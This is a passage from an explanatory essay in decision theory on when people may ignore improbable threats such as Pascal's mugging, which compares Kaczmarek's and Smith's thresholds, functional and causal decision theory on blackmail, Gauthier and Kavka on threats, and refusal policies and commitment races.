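| C | 200 | 1 | 200 | 102.49 |

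If the cutoff is 100, you may ignore A and C and treat B as certain, even though the only model that favours B has a credence of 2%. (The draft gives B's average as 98.2, which is a slip.)

Under his revised principle, which doesn't average distances, an outcome is outlandish if it happens only on models that you scarcely believe and that together receive a tiny share of your credence. You may ignore outlandish outcomes, but you must weigh all others by their expected value. You can't ignore the device in the garage, because half your credence is in string theory, or the snow, because ordinary models of the weather allow for it. You may ignore the spell, because it works only on models that include magic.

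This brings probability back, although Kaczmarek now applies it to models instead of outcomes. He doesn't say how small a "tiny" share is, so the principle is somewhat arbitrary, like Buffon's threshold. It does block the mugger's usual tactic of naming more victims, because a larger number gives Bob no reason to believe in magic.

Kaczmarek admits that the warlord could be lying too, so his principle doesn't protect people from every fraud. He expects that a mugger who keeps raising the stakes will eventually have to claim something fantastic, because there is a limit to what one person can realistically do. But that limit may be high enough to allow enormous stakes. Balfour's stranger in the pub claims that ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, in a story involving a plague, a vaccine and an unpaid electricity bill. None of these requires magic, so Pascal's descendant would probably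 still have to calculate the expected value.

Because the principle only *permits* people to ignore outlandish outcomes, it also lets them choose the worse of two bets. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally unlikely to pay off, and one prize is twice the other. You could ignore the larger prize but not the smaller one, and so choose the bet with the smaller prize. Kaczmarek notes that a stricter principle that required people to ignore both prizes would prevent this. He still leans towards the permissive version, because magic is a genuine possibility.

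### Risks that would need explaining

Martin Smith (not the Smith who defended probability thresholds in 2014) also ignores the far-fetched in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, but he uses a different test. He asks how much more explanation an event would need than its absence, given the agent's evidence. If a letter posted across town takes a month to arrive, that needs explaining because something must have gone wrong, whereas somebody winning a fair lottery needs no explanation beyond luck.

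Smith calls events that would need a lot of extra explanation abnormal, and risk measured in this way is normic risk. In his theory, each state of the world has a degree of abnormality, which is zero for the most normal states and a higher whole number for stranger ones. The agent sets a threshold, drops every state above it and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

**Normic expected utility of an act = the sum, over all states, of P(state, given that nothing too abnormal happens) × utility of the act in that state**

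Smith's agent can rationally choose either the act with the highest normic expected utility or the one with the highest ordinary expected utility, so she is as free as Kaczmarek's to take a mugger seriously. But she must either ignore all the states above the threshold or count them all, so she can't ignore the larger of two outlandish prizes and then bet on the smaller.

Normic risk also avoids most of the trouble that Bob had when he split the loss of his house into a fire and a flood, each improbable enough to ignore. Suppose instead that the fire has an abnormality of 3 and the flood an abnormality of 4. To explain how Bob lost his house, it is enough to explain whichever of the two happened, so the loss needs no more explanation than a fire does:

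**Abnormality of (A or B) = the lower of A's abnormality and B's abnormality**

If Bob ignores everything with an abnormality above 2, he ignores the fire, the flood and the loss of the house. If he ignores only what is above 3, he has to consider the loss. His description of the danger makes some difference, since he can ignore the flood if he lists it separately, but he still has to consider the fire. However he divides a danger that he must consider, he must also consider at least one of its parts.

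Under this rule, Bob can't ignore any ticket in a fair lottery, however many tickets there are. Suppose a threatener will draw one ticket from a million and burn down Bob's house if it is number 7. Some ticket must be drawn, so "one of the tickets is drawn" has an abnormality of zero. By the rule, at least one ticket must then have an abnormality of zero, and since no ticket is stranger than any other, they all do, including number 7. Bob would likewise take every number into account when the extortionist drew one from 1 to 100, so the extortionist couldn't lead him into circular preferences.

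Ignoring risks can be dangerous if they don't accumulate. Suppose the police look into each of the 10,000 bomb threats that the mayor receives, and each could be real only if the police had made some bizarre mistake. If she may ignore each threat, she may also ignore the possibility that *any* of them is real, because that possibility is just as abnormal as the least abnormal threat. But if each is still as likely to be real as before, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Evaluating all the threats together solved this problem for a probability threshold, but it doesn't help with a normic threshold. Smith's theory would let her use ordinary expected utility and investigate, but it wouldn't require her to.

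### Three objections to normic risk

Lundgren and Stefánsson, who reject probability thresholds, have also raised three objections to Smith's theory.

One problem with ignoring far-fetched possibilities is that it can permit a choice that is never better than another and might be worse. Suppose Bob can throw the stranger's letter away or send an insulting reply. Each is worth 1 to him in every normal state, but the reply is worth −1 if the stranger is a sorcerer who would take revenge. If Bob ignores sorcery, the two options are equally good and he may send the reply, although throwing the letter away is clearly safer.

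Smith offers two answers. He could accept the result, since someone who may ignore sorcery may also ignore the only difference between the options. Or he could break ties by ordinary expected utility, in which case Bob throws the letter away. Tie-breaking didn't fix naive discounting, but it works here because Smith's agent drops the same states from every option. A dominated option can therefore at best tie, and the tie-breaker then rules it out.

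Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that people could ignore risks that are easy to deal with. Diabetes, Addison's disease and hypothyroidism are all physiologically abnormal, and all have effective treatments. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, and that a doctor considers these diseases in light of a patient's symptoms.

They anticipate this and point to Lyme disease, which may have no clear symptoms early on. Smith imagines booking a trip abroad and wondering whether he is in the early stages of the disease. He has no fever or rash, and as far as he knows, no tick has bitten him. He thinks he may ignore the possibility. If he found a tick bite, his having the disease would need less explanation, and if he had a rash, his *not* having it would need more, because something else would have to have caused the rash. Either discovery would narrow the gap between how much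 explanation each possibility needs, and he might then have to consider the disease.

This answers the Lyme disease case well, but the objection about cost still has some force. With the tie-breaker, Smith would accept a free pill that prevented an abnormal illness, yet he could refuse the pill if it cost a penny, however terrible the illness was.

Their remaining objection is that the most severe dangers may also be the most abnormal. Building materials often give off a little radon, a radioactive gas, but very high levels are unusual and far more harmful. Smith answers that a level isn't abnormal just because it differs from the average. If Bob knows only that radon levels are usually low, a high level in his own walls needs no special explanation. It would need one if he had tested the walls and found nothing, and he might then be entitled to ignore the possibility.

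Smith agrees, however, that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe dangers, and he thinks it should. He uses Balfour's story of the driver who might crash into an envoy and cause a nuclear war. The driver ought to choose a shop based on the length of the journey and the price of the groceries, but the possibility of war could outweigh both if the driver considered it. A theory that required us to consider every sufficiently severe danger would also require Bob to consider the stranger's letter.

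### Taking it for granted that a threat is empty

Bob might give a simpler defence. He believes the threat is empty, and people normally reason from what they believe without considering the chance that they are wrong.

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, illustrate how ordinary it is to ignore some possibilities. Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes or pay a $5 fine. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has only an even chance of stopping near the shop. He compares a certain cost of $3 with an expected cost of $4.50 and takes the express. He ignores the possibility that fares have changed or that someone will rob him on the way. He would run out of time if he tried to consider everything that could go wrong.

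Ignoring these possibilities usually does little harm. Suppose Renzo also considers a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ticket machine will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. His expected costs become $3.0003 and $4.5002, so he still takes the express.

Ross and Schroeder hold that people who believe something automatically tend to treat it as true when reasoning, but stop doing so when the harm from being wrong is salient. In one of their examples, a fridge holds an almond butter sandwich and a peanut butter sandwich that look the same, and Hannah has told Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. Sarah gives that sandwich to a friend who has no allergies. When the visitor is instead her nephew Algernon, who has a severe peanut allergy, she gives him tuna. Her evidence is as good as before, but she no longer takes Hannah's word for granted. Wimmer (2021) says that a person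 in this position relies on her credence instead of her belief.

Some philosophers conclude that Sarah doesn't know which sandwich is which when Algernon is visiting. This view is called pragmatic encroachment, which Ganson defines as the thesis that practical matters, such as the harm from acting on a false belief, can affect whether the belief is justified or amounts to knowledge. Other philosophers could say that Sarah still knows but shouldn't rely on what she knows. On both views, she shouldn't give Algernon the sandwich on the right.

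Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, gives a more precise condition. Someone believes a claim only if assuming it would not change their answer to any question that currently interests them, or their reasons for that answer. Most of us believe that the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415. But suppose we could make a child briefly happy by accepting a bet that would send all of humanity to "The Bad Place" if the date were wrong. We would decline the bet, but we would accept it if told to assume the date is right. So while we consider the bet, we don't believe the date in Weatherson's sense.

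If paying the stranger $10 lowers the chance of disaster by one in a billion, Bob maximizes expected utility by paying once the threatened harm exceeds $10 billion. If he assumes that the threat is empty, he should keep his money however large the threatened harm is. He can use this assumption to skip the calculation when the harm is below $10 billion, but above that the two answers differ, so he can no longer rely on the assumption to justify refusing.

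The threatener can bring this about just by naming a large enough figure, which also draws attention to how bad a mistake would be. A threatener can choose a harm for its effect on what Bob takes for granted, whereas Algernon didn't develop an allergy in order to get the tuna sandwich.

Bob could hold on to his belief regardless. Weatherson describes a stubborn man who uses a street directory to get around Melbourne and takes the same book on hikes, although it leaves out many trails and shows almost none of the terrain. He really does rely on his maps, but he is irrational to use them everywhere. If Bob treats every confident belief this way, he will also give Algernon the sandwich on the right.

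Weatherson (2024), in *Rationality*, distinguishes two mistakes that someone like Bob could make: holding an unreasonable belief and misjudging the stakes of relying on a reasonable one. Coraline can win $1 if the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415, but if it didn't, she must pay the number of dollars written on a slip of paper. The slip says a billion, but she is convinced that it says ten, so she accepts. Her belief about the battle is reasonable, but her mistake about the stakes keeps her from noticing that she should stop taking the date for granted. Similarly, Bob could have excellent reasons to think a threat is empty and still be wrong to rely on them because he misjudged how much he could lose.

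Weatherson's current view leaves Bob one way to keep believing the threat is empty when the figure gets larger. Weatherson no longer assumes that asking what to do is the same as asking which option has the highest expected utility. If Bob should refuse for some other reason, he can give the same answer whether or not he assumes the threat is empty, but he would need that reason first.

In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) suggests that a decision-maker's goals help determine which possibilities are relevant to a choice. This would explain why Bob needn't think about sorcerers when choosing a sandwich. But it gives him less reason to ignore the threat to his town in the stranger's letter, because he also wants to keep the town safe.

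### A bomb hoax

None of these accounts clearly lets people ignore a threat that is improbable but mundane. Suppose a caller threatens to bomb a shopping centre unless its manager pays him $5,000, and there is no time to evacuate. She thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he has a bomb and will use it if she refuses, and no chance that he will use it if she pays. The bomb would kill 20 people. If she values each life at $10 million, her expected loss from refusing is $20,000, so she should pay if she considers only this call.

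On Kaczmarek's principle, she can't ignore the bomb, because criminals sometimes plant bombs and she wouldn't have to revise her model of the world if this caller had planted one.

Smith's theory gives a less definite answer. A real bomb would need explanation, since the caller must have obtained explosives and carried them past the guards. But the call needs an explanation even if there is no bomb. If hoaxes are common, "he is a hoaxer" easily explains it, so the bomb may still need more explanation than its absence. But if all she knows is that 1 in 10,000 of these callers is serious, she is like someone who knows only the average level of radon. A statistic by itself doesn't make the exception abnormal, so she has to consider the possibility that this caller is serious.

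This would change if the guards searched the building thoroughly and found nothing. A real bomb would then mean that they had somehow missed it, so she might be allowed to ignore the caller. If he mentioned a locked storeroom that they hadn't checked, she would have to consider his threat again.

| Possibility | May she ignore it on Kaczmarek's principle? | May she ignore it on Smith's theory? |
|---|---|---|
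| A stranger can kill by magic | Yes | Yes, if her threshold is suitable |
| It snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days | No | Probably, as Kaczmarek reads Smith |
| The caller's bomb is real, and she has only statistics | No | Probably not |
| The caller's bomb is real, although a thorough search found nothing | No | Probably |

She could also try assuming that he is bluffing. But at these odds, refusing to pay $5,000 is the better choice only if the threatened harm is below $50 million, or five deaths. She could therefore dismiss a threat without doing the arithmetic only if he threatened to kill fewer than five people.

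## Refusing as a policy when threateners predict the answer

The manager of the shopping centre can't dismiss the caller's bomb threat as far-fetched, and with a credence of 1 in 10,000 she expects to lose more by refusing than by paying. But if the caller chose her because he expected her to pay, he might never have rung a manager who refused all such demands. Carla, who kept her $10 although she thought the writer 40% likely to blow up the dam, can defend her refusal in the same way, and her argument doesn't depend on a low credence in the threat.

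### Donald and Stormy

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a case in which the target has no doubt about the harm. Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmail. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, and both of them suffer. Paying would hurt him less. Stormy knows this, so she has good reason to blackmail him. If she knew that he would expose her however much it hurt him, she would leave him alone.

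Suppose that, when blackmailed, Donald loses 1 if he pays and 9 if he refuses. Stormy predicts his response correctly with probability *a*, and she blackmails him only if she expects him to pay. She therefore blackmails him with probability 1 − *a* if he is the kind of person who refuses, and with probability *a* if he is the kind who pays.

**Expected loss of a refuser = 9 × (1 − *a*)**

**Expected loss of a payer = *a***

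The two losses are equal when *a* is 0.9. Above that, it is better to be a refuser.

| Chance that Stormy predicts correctly | Refuser's expected loss | Payer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If Stormy predicts Donald's answer no better than a coin toss, she blackmails refusers as often as payers, and Donald gains nothing by being a refuser. The worse the threatened harm, the more accurate her predictions must be for refusing to be his better policy. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad for him as paying, she must be right more than 99.9% of the time.

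### What to do once the letter has arrived

Both sides in the dispute over this case can accept these figures. They disagree about what Donald should do if Stormy blackmails him anyway.

Someone who follows causal decision theory chooses by comparing what each act would cause. Stormy has already made her demand, and nothing Donald does now can undo it, so he pays and loses 1 rather than refusing and losing 9. Followers of evidential decision theory, the main traditional alternative, choose the act they would be happiest to learn they had chosen, and they pay too.

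Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, instead treat a decision as the output of a procedure and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a blackmailer who predicts Donald well has something like a copy of his reasoning in her head. So when Donald imagines refusing, he should also imagine that she predicted it, in which case she probably wouldn't have written to him.

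"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" describes a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her target $1 million each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory pay $1,000 to save $1 million. A follower of functional decision theory refuses, even after receiving the blackmail letter.

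She doesn't refuse at any price, however. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. Refusing then has an expected cost of $900, while a payer always receives the letter and loses $1,000. If the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, which seems to be a slip for 0.11%.)

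They also describe a demand from someone who has no power over the harm. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if the house is clean and she will pay him $1,000, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying would be evidence that she has no termites, so a follower of evidential decision theory pays. Followers of the other two theories refuse, because paying has no effect on termites.

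Schwarz thinks refusing in a case like Donald's can be absurd. Suppose you get a letter from a blackmailer who knows a secret that would ruin you, and a single payment of $1 would keep it safe. She rarely misjudges people, but she has misjudged you. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else. A follower of functional decision theory accepts ruin to save $1, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such letters. Schwarz replies that "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the letter has come, and asks how having been less likely to receive it could still be relevant.

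Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of causal decision theory would pay beforehand for a way to bind himself to refuse. With *a* at 95%, for example, binding himself would cut Donald's expected loss from 0.95 to 0.45, so he should pay up to 0.5 for it. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act as though you had, which saves the expense of binding yourself. A causal decision theorist can answer that Donald changes what Stormy does by binding himself beforehand, but refusing afterwards only affects whether he is ruined.

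Yudkowsky and Soares get more support from a case that involves no threat. A driver finds you dying in the desert and offers you a lift to the city if you will pay her $1,000 when you get there. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. If you follow causal decision theory, you won't pay, because once you are in the city you have nothing more to gain by paying. The driver will probably detect this and leave you to die. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people intuitively think it is rational to pay her in the city, even though the lift is already over.

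### Which agents do better?

If 1,000 Donalds would refuse and 1,000 would pay, and Stormy is right about 95% of each group, she blackmails 50 refusers and 950 payers. The blackmailed refusers lose 9 each, or 450 in total, and the blackmailed payers lose 1 each, or 950 in total. The refusers do better as a group, but each of the 50 she blackmails would have lost only 1 by paying.

Schwarz grants that selfish refusers may do better on average. He prefers to compare how well people do once they face a given choice, however they came to face it. By that test, those who pay do better. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the comparison must also include the refusers who never hear from Stormy, because their way of deciding keeps her away. More arithmetic won't settle which comparison is right, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

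Schwarz also points out that someone might punish followers of functional decision theory by giving them worse options than everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that no theory does well against an enemy who punishes people for holding it. They claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what people do, not how they decide. They concede that fairness is hard to define. If someone punishes whoever acts like a copy of one particular agent, that agent always loses, even though the punishment depends only on actions. Schwarz sees no independent definition of fairness on which functional decision theory always comes out ahead.

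Another difficulty is that Donald has to imagine his procedure giving an answer it doesn't give. If it leads him to refuse, supposing that it leads him to pay is like supposing that 2 + 2 is 5. Mathematicians can derive anything from a false equation, and Schwarz knows of no good account of what would follow from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one their theory's main drawback, but point out that people reason comfortably about mathematical conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Donald may not need such an account. Schwarz wonders why he couldn't simply ask what would happen if he were the kind of person who refuses, since he could really have been that kind of person. Donald needs only that question to compare 9 × (1 − *a*) with *a*.

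In the comments on his post, Schwarz discusses a reader's alternative defense of refusal. The Donald reading the letter may exist only in Stormy's prediction of what the real Donald would do, and if he refuses, she will never write to the real one. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That reply seems right against a human blackmailer, because nobody predicts a person by creating a conscious copy of him.

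### Intending to refuse, and refusing

The dispute resembles an older one about nuclear deterrence. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, argued that an intention can have effects even if nobody acts on it. A small country may deter an invasion by being disposed to resist, even if resistance would be suicidal. So it can be rational to form an intention that would be irrational to carry out. But a rational person may be unable to form it. If Donald knows that he will have overwhelming reasons to pay once Stormy blackmails him, he can't sincerely intend to refuse, and if she reads him well, she will know that he doesn't intend to.

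Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, discusses Kavka's puzzle about such intentions. A billionaire will give you $1 million at midnight if he detects that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By eight o'clock you will already have the money or not, so Kavka thinks drinking the toxin would be irrational. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because only someone prepared to drink it can form the intention, and a person who forms it and drinks gains $1 million and suffers only a day's illness.

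Donald can't use this argument unchanged. Someone who drinks the toxin is better off than if she had never formed the intention, whereas someone who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if she had never made it. In Gauthier's example, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair unless his neighbour keeps helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops helping anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer without a lane, even though he would prefer to maintain it alone.

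Gauthier once thought it could be rational to carry out such a threat. MacIntosh (2013) explains in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that, in Gauthier's earlier theory, an act was rational if it had been best to form the intention to do it. By 1994, Gauthier required the person to expect, when the time came to act, that she would still be better off than if she had never formed the intention.

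Like the farmer making his threat, Donald commits himself to something he would rather not do, hoping he will never have to do it. If he meets only one blackmailer in his life and she misjudges him, he loses 9 by refusing, whereas he would have lost only 1 without the commitment. So Gauthier's later test seems to favour paying in Schwarz's case, although his earlier one favours refusing if Stormy predicts well enough.

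A policy that covers many threats can pass the later test. Gauthier describes a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose that 20 people consider blackmailing Donald during his life, and each predicts his response with 95% accuracy. If he is a payer, he can expect 19 demands and a total loss of 19, while a policy of refusing reduces this to one demand and a loss of 9. He loses 8 more by refusing that demand than he would by paying it, but his total expected loss is still 10 lower than a payer's.

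Suppose that Donald would lose 1,000 by refusing, and that each of the 20 blackmailers misjudges one person in 10,000. A refuser's expected loss is 2, compared with about 20 for a payer. If a letter does arrive, a follower of functional decision theory refuses and loses 1,000. On Gauthier's test, Donald should pay, because the policy can't have saved him anything like 1,000. But if he already knows that he would pay, he can't sincerely adopt the policy. Gauthier accepts a similar limit on what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed. A rational person can't sincerely make one, even if it would almost certainly work.

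Kavka doesn't accept that a useful intention makes the intended act rational. Forming an intention and carrying it out are separate acts, and he thinks we may judge them differently. His view explains why people find the $1 case so uncomfortable, but Donald still needs a way to become a refuser without being persuaded that he should refuse.

Donald could solve this problem by changing what he cares about. If giving in would hurt his pride by 10, he would lose 11 by paying and 9 by refusing, so he would refuse while still following causal decision theory. Schwarz favours this solution and suggests that evolution may have favoured it too. MacIntosh argues more generally that revising your aims is rational when it serves your original aims, and that calling this bad faith is contradictory.

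Limited pride stops Donald from paying only when the threatened harm is small enough, though. If he would lose 12 instead of 9 from Stormy revealing his secret, he would pay 11 despite his pride. If his pride had no limit, he would let a city burn rather than give a blackmailer $10.

### When the threatened harm is enormous

Bob's stranger, who can name any figure he likes, raises the same difficulty for any refusal policy that rests on expected utility. Suppose that *R* is the probability that a refuser receives a particular threat, and *P* is the probability that a payer receives it. Paying costs *C* and removes the danger. Refusing leads to a harm of size *H* with probability *q*. A policy of refusing is better if:

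***R* × *q* × *H* < *P* × *C***

Donald is certain of the harm, so *q* is 1 and he needs a small *R*. Bob's *q* is one in a billion, so his *R* can be much larger. If the stranger demands $10 and threatens $50 billion of damage, Bob expects to lose $50 by refusing a letter once it has arrived. A policy of refusing is still better for him if it cuts the number of such letters by more than four-fifths.

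| Threatened harm | Expected loss from refusing one letter | How often refusers must receive letters, compared with payers, for refusal to be the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 | Less than 1/5 as often |
| $1 trillion | $1,000 | Less than 1/100 as often |
| $50 trillion | $50,000 | Less than 1/5,000 as often |

If the stranger threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 lives and Bob's credence doesn't fall to match, no human could predict Bob well enough to make refusing the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that utilities are bounded so that every expected utility is finite, but one very large threat can still determine the choice. Someone who adopts functional decision theory therefore needs another defence against Pascal's mugging, such as a credence that falls as the threatened harm grows.

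A refusal policy removes one reason for naming huge figures, because threateners gain nothing by raising the figure if Bob refuses regardless of its size. The remaining risk comes from people who misjudge him and people who don't care how he will respond.

### How often a target must refuse

Bob doesn't have to refuse every demand to make threats unprofitable. Suppose that a threatener gains *G* if the target complies, and that carrying out the threat after a refusal costs her *K*. She always carries it out, and making the threat costs her nothing. If the target complies with probability *r*, she can expect to gain:

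***r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *K***

If she would gain nothing by keeping quiet, threatening doesn't pay when this is below zero, which happens when:

***r* < *K* / (*G* + *K*)**

With *G* = 100 and *K* = 20, the limit is 20/120, or one in six. If the target complies less often than that, the threatener has an expected loss.

Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and would have to spend $500 to press her button, so Bob can comply just under a third of the time without giving a threatener who knows his policy a reason to threaten him. This policy also helps him if Alice threatens him in the false belief that he always pays. His expected loss is then about $7,000, compared with $10,000 if he refuses every time.

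But a threatener doesn't carry out an empty threat, so they lose only what it takes to make it. If they lose *M* by making a threat, the limit becomes (*K* + *M*) / (*G* + *K*). For an empty threat, *K* is zero, so the limit is *M*/*G*.

| Threatener | Gain if the target complies | Expected cost after a refusal | Cost of making the threat | Threatening doesn't pay if compliance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
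| The example above | 100 | 20 | 0 | 16.7% |
| Alice, if she is certain to press the button | $1,000 | $500 | 0 | 33.3% |
| Alice, if she is 30% likely to press it | $1,000 | $150 | 0 | 13.0% |
| A bluffer | $1,000 | 0 | $1 | 0.1% |

Near-total refusal is therefore necessary against bluffers, who probably send most of the threats that deserve near-zero credence. Refusing an empty threat also does the target no harm. If Bob can't tell how much a threatener stands to gain or lose, he can't calculate the limit, so he is safest refusing every time.

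Complying at random has practical problems too. Threateners have to know how often Bob complies, and he must not give in just because the danger looks serious. He must also randomize only once per threat. If he instead complies with each request 30% of the time and Alice can ask three times before she has to press the button, the chance he gives in is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

A related strategy works for bargaining, where both parties may be entitled to something. The target decides what a fair deal would give the other party, which we can call *F*, and accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that she does worse than *F* on average:

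***r* < (*F* + *K*) / (*G* + *K*)**

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree how to split it, and otherwise get nothing. One of them insists on $60. If a fair share is $50, the other should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $60 earns a little under $50 on average. *K* is zero here because the first person loses only the deal if the other refuses.

If a collision would be very bad for both sides, the target can give way nearly every time and the threatener still gains nothing by threatening. For example, two drivers are heading towards each other on a narrow road. A driver gains 4 if the other swerves and loses 50 if they crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be worth 1 on average to each driver. If one driver announces that she won't swerve, the other can swerve up to 51/54 of the time, or about 94%, without giving her more than the coin toss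 would.

This strategy is much gentler than refusing everything, and it loses less when two people disagree about what is fair. Extortion is simpler because Alice isn't entitled to anything for leaving her button alone, so *F* is zero and the limit is again *K* / (*G* + *K*).

### Threateners can have policies too

Suppose Alice decides to threaten everybody and to press the button on anyone who refuses, whatever she expects them to do. Bob's policy of refusing can't protect him from her. Since she will threaten him anyway, he does better to pay. Threateners can thus try the same strategy as refusers, committing to a policy in order to make the other side back down.

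The outcomes, with losses as negative numbers, are as follows.

| | Bob refuses whatever happens | Bob pays if Alice threatens him |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens everybody** | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |
| **Alice threatens only people she expects to pay** | Alice $0, Bob $0 | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 |

Two pairs of policies are stable, meaning that neither person can do better by changing policy alone. In one, Alice threatens only likely payers and Bob refuses to pay, so she doesn't threaten him. In the other, Alice threatens everybody and Bob pays her $1,000. They could end up with either pair even if they predicted each other perfectly, so being predictable doesn't by itself favour the target.

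The positions aren't quite symmetrical. Against a given target, Alice never earns more by threatening everybody than by threatening only likely payers, and threatening everybody loses her $500 whenever the target refuses. The harsher policy benefits her only if more than a third of the refusers give in when they learn of it, the same threshold as before. If Bob and people like him ignore her policy, she has no reason to adopt it.

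On the other hand, a clash is 20 times as bad for Bob as for Alice. If each hopes the other will back down, Bob has more reason to give in. Gauthier suggests that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people, and that it may be rational to adopt a policy of resisting anyone who makes them. He offers this only as a possibility, and the table gives some reason to doubt it, because a threatener and a payer can each be making the best response to the other.

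In the example with the computer program, Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer acts on her prediction of the target, so the reasoning starts from the target's policy. Their argument for refusing would be incomplete if she instead had a policy of her own and expected the target to adapt to it.

### Commitment races

If whoever commits first can make the other person adapt, each side has reason to bind itself before the other does. This is called a commitment race. Alice wants to lock in her threat before Bob locks in his refusal, and Bob wants to lock in his refusal first. If both commit, Alice presses the button, Bob loses $10,000, and she loses $500.

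Hurrying also means committing before you know much. Bob might bind himself to ignore every letter that mentions the dam, and then ignore one from an engineer warning him about a crack. Alice might set up a machine that presses the button automatically, and then find out that Bob put all his money in a trust last week and can't pay her.

Bob could try to leave the race by refusing to care who committed first. When he learns that Alice has bound herself, he doesn't have to adapt to her commitment. He can reason that if people like him always gave in to such commitments, more people would make them. If Alice foresees that he will reason this way, she gains nothing by committing early. But she could reason about his refusal in the same way. Each would then have to predict a person who is predicting them, and one of them would eventually have to stop and choose. There seems to be no general principle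 for deciding who that should be.

Limiting the damage is easier. Bob can commit to refusing extortion while staying free to act on honest warnings, and announce this before anyone has prepared a threat. He can also comply at random, within the limits above, so that a clash doesn't always end in disaster. Some researchers propose giving an agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something harmless.

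### Stones, and people who pretend to be stones

Bob's policy doesn't affect whether boulders roll down a hill, so he should get out of their way. The same is true of the crack in the dam and, in practice, of a threatener who will threaten everybody, whatever their policies, and carry out the threat against anyone who refuses. Refusing him prevents neither the threat nor the harm. If paying would satisfy him and wouldn't attract other threateners, Bob should pay whenever the payment is smaller than the harm he expects from refusing.

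This gives threateners a reason to look like boulders. A blackmailer can hand the threat over to a program that nobody can stop, or send an employee who has no authority to negotiate. The program doesn't respond to Bob, but the blackmailer started it because she expected him to pay. Bob should therefore consider why she started it. If she wouldn't have done so against a target she expected to refuse, the program is an ordinary threat, even though nobody can call it off.

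Sometimes Bob can't tell which senders would have threatened him whatever his policy and which wrote only because he pays. Suppose he receives 100 demands that look equally unstoppable, each asking for $1,000 and each of which would cost him $10,000 if he refused. If he pays them all, he loses $100,000. If he had been a refuser, he would have lost $10,000 for each demand that would have come anyway, so refusing is the better policy only if there are fewer than 10 of those. If each sender could do $1 million of damage, even one such demand in 1,000 would be enough to cancel the advantage of refusing.

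## How threateners adapt, and what organisations' experience shows

Someone who learns that Bob ignores weak threats can leave him alone or send him a stronger one. The easiest way to strengthen a threat is to name a larger harm, but this fails if Bob ignores small probabilities or if his credence falls in proportion to the size of the harm. The threatener then has to raise his credence by showing that she is able and willing to do the harm.

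A threatener can raise her target's credence by carrying out part of the threat in advance, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes is a way to show commitment. Suppose a hacker threatens to shut down Bob's online shop for a week, and Bob gives the threat a credence of one in 10,000. The hacker then announces a ten-minute outage, and it happens on time. If that is 5,000 times as likely when she can carry out the attack as when she is bluffing, Bob's credence should rise to about one in three.

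The outage is better evidence that she can carry out a week-long attack than that she would, because the longer attack might cost her far more or get her arrested. It is no evidence that she would leave him alone if he paid. Some threats are hard or impossible to demonstrate on a small scale. A threatener who can act only in the distant future can demonstrate little now, and a stranger who claims powers from outside the Matrix would have to perform a smaller miracle first, like the mugger who opened a gap in the sky.

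### Ignoring claims and ignoring evidence

A target who ignores mere claims may still respond to evidence, and threateners will treat him differently from a target who ignores both. Suppose 1,000 people a year each demand $1,000 from Bob and threaten a week-long outage that would cost him $20,000, but only ten of them could cause one. A ten-minute sample outage costs the sender $200 and Bob $500.

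| Bob's policy | What senders do if they know it | Bob's loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone who makes the claim | All 1,000 write, and nobody bothers with a sample | $1,000,000 |
| Pay only after a sample | The ten who can attack each provide one | $15,000 |
| Never pay, whatever the evidence | Nobody gains by providing a sample | $20,000 for each sender who attacks anyway |

Asking for evidence gets rid of the bluffers, but it also gives the ten who aren't bluffing a reason to harm Bob before he has refused to pay. Each of them makes an $800 profit, which may encourage more people to learn how to attack. Never paying costs Bob even less if fewer than 7.5% of the ten would attack him anyway.

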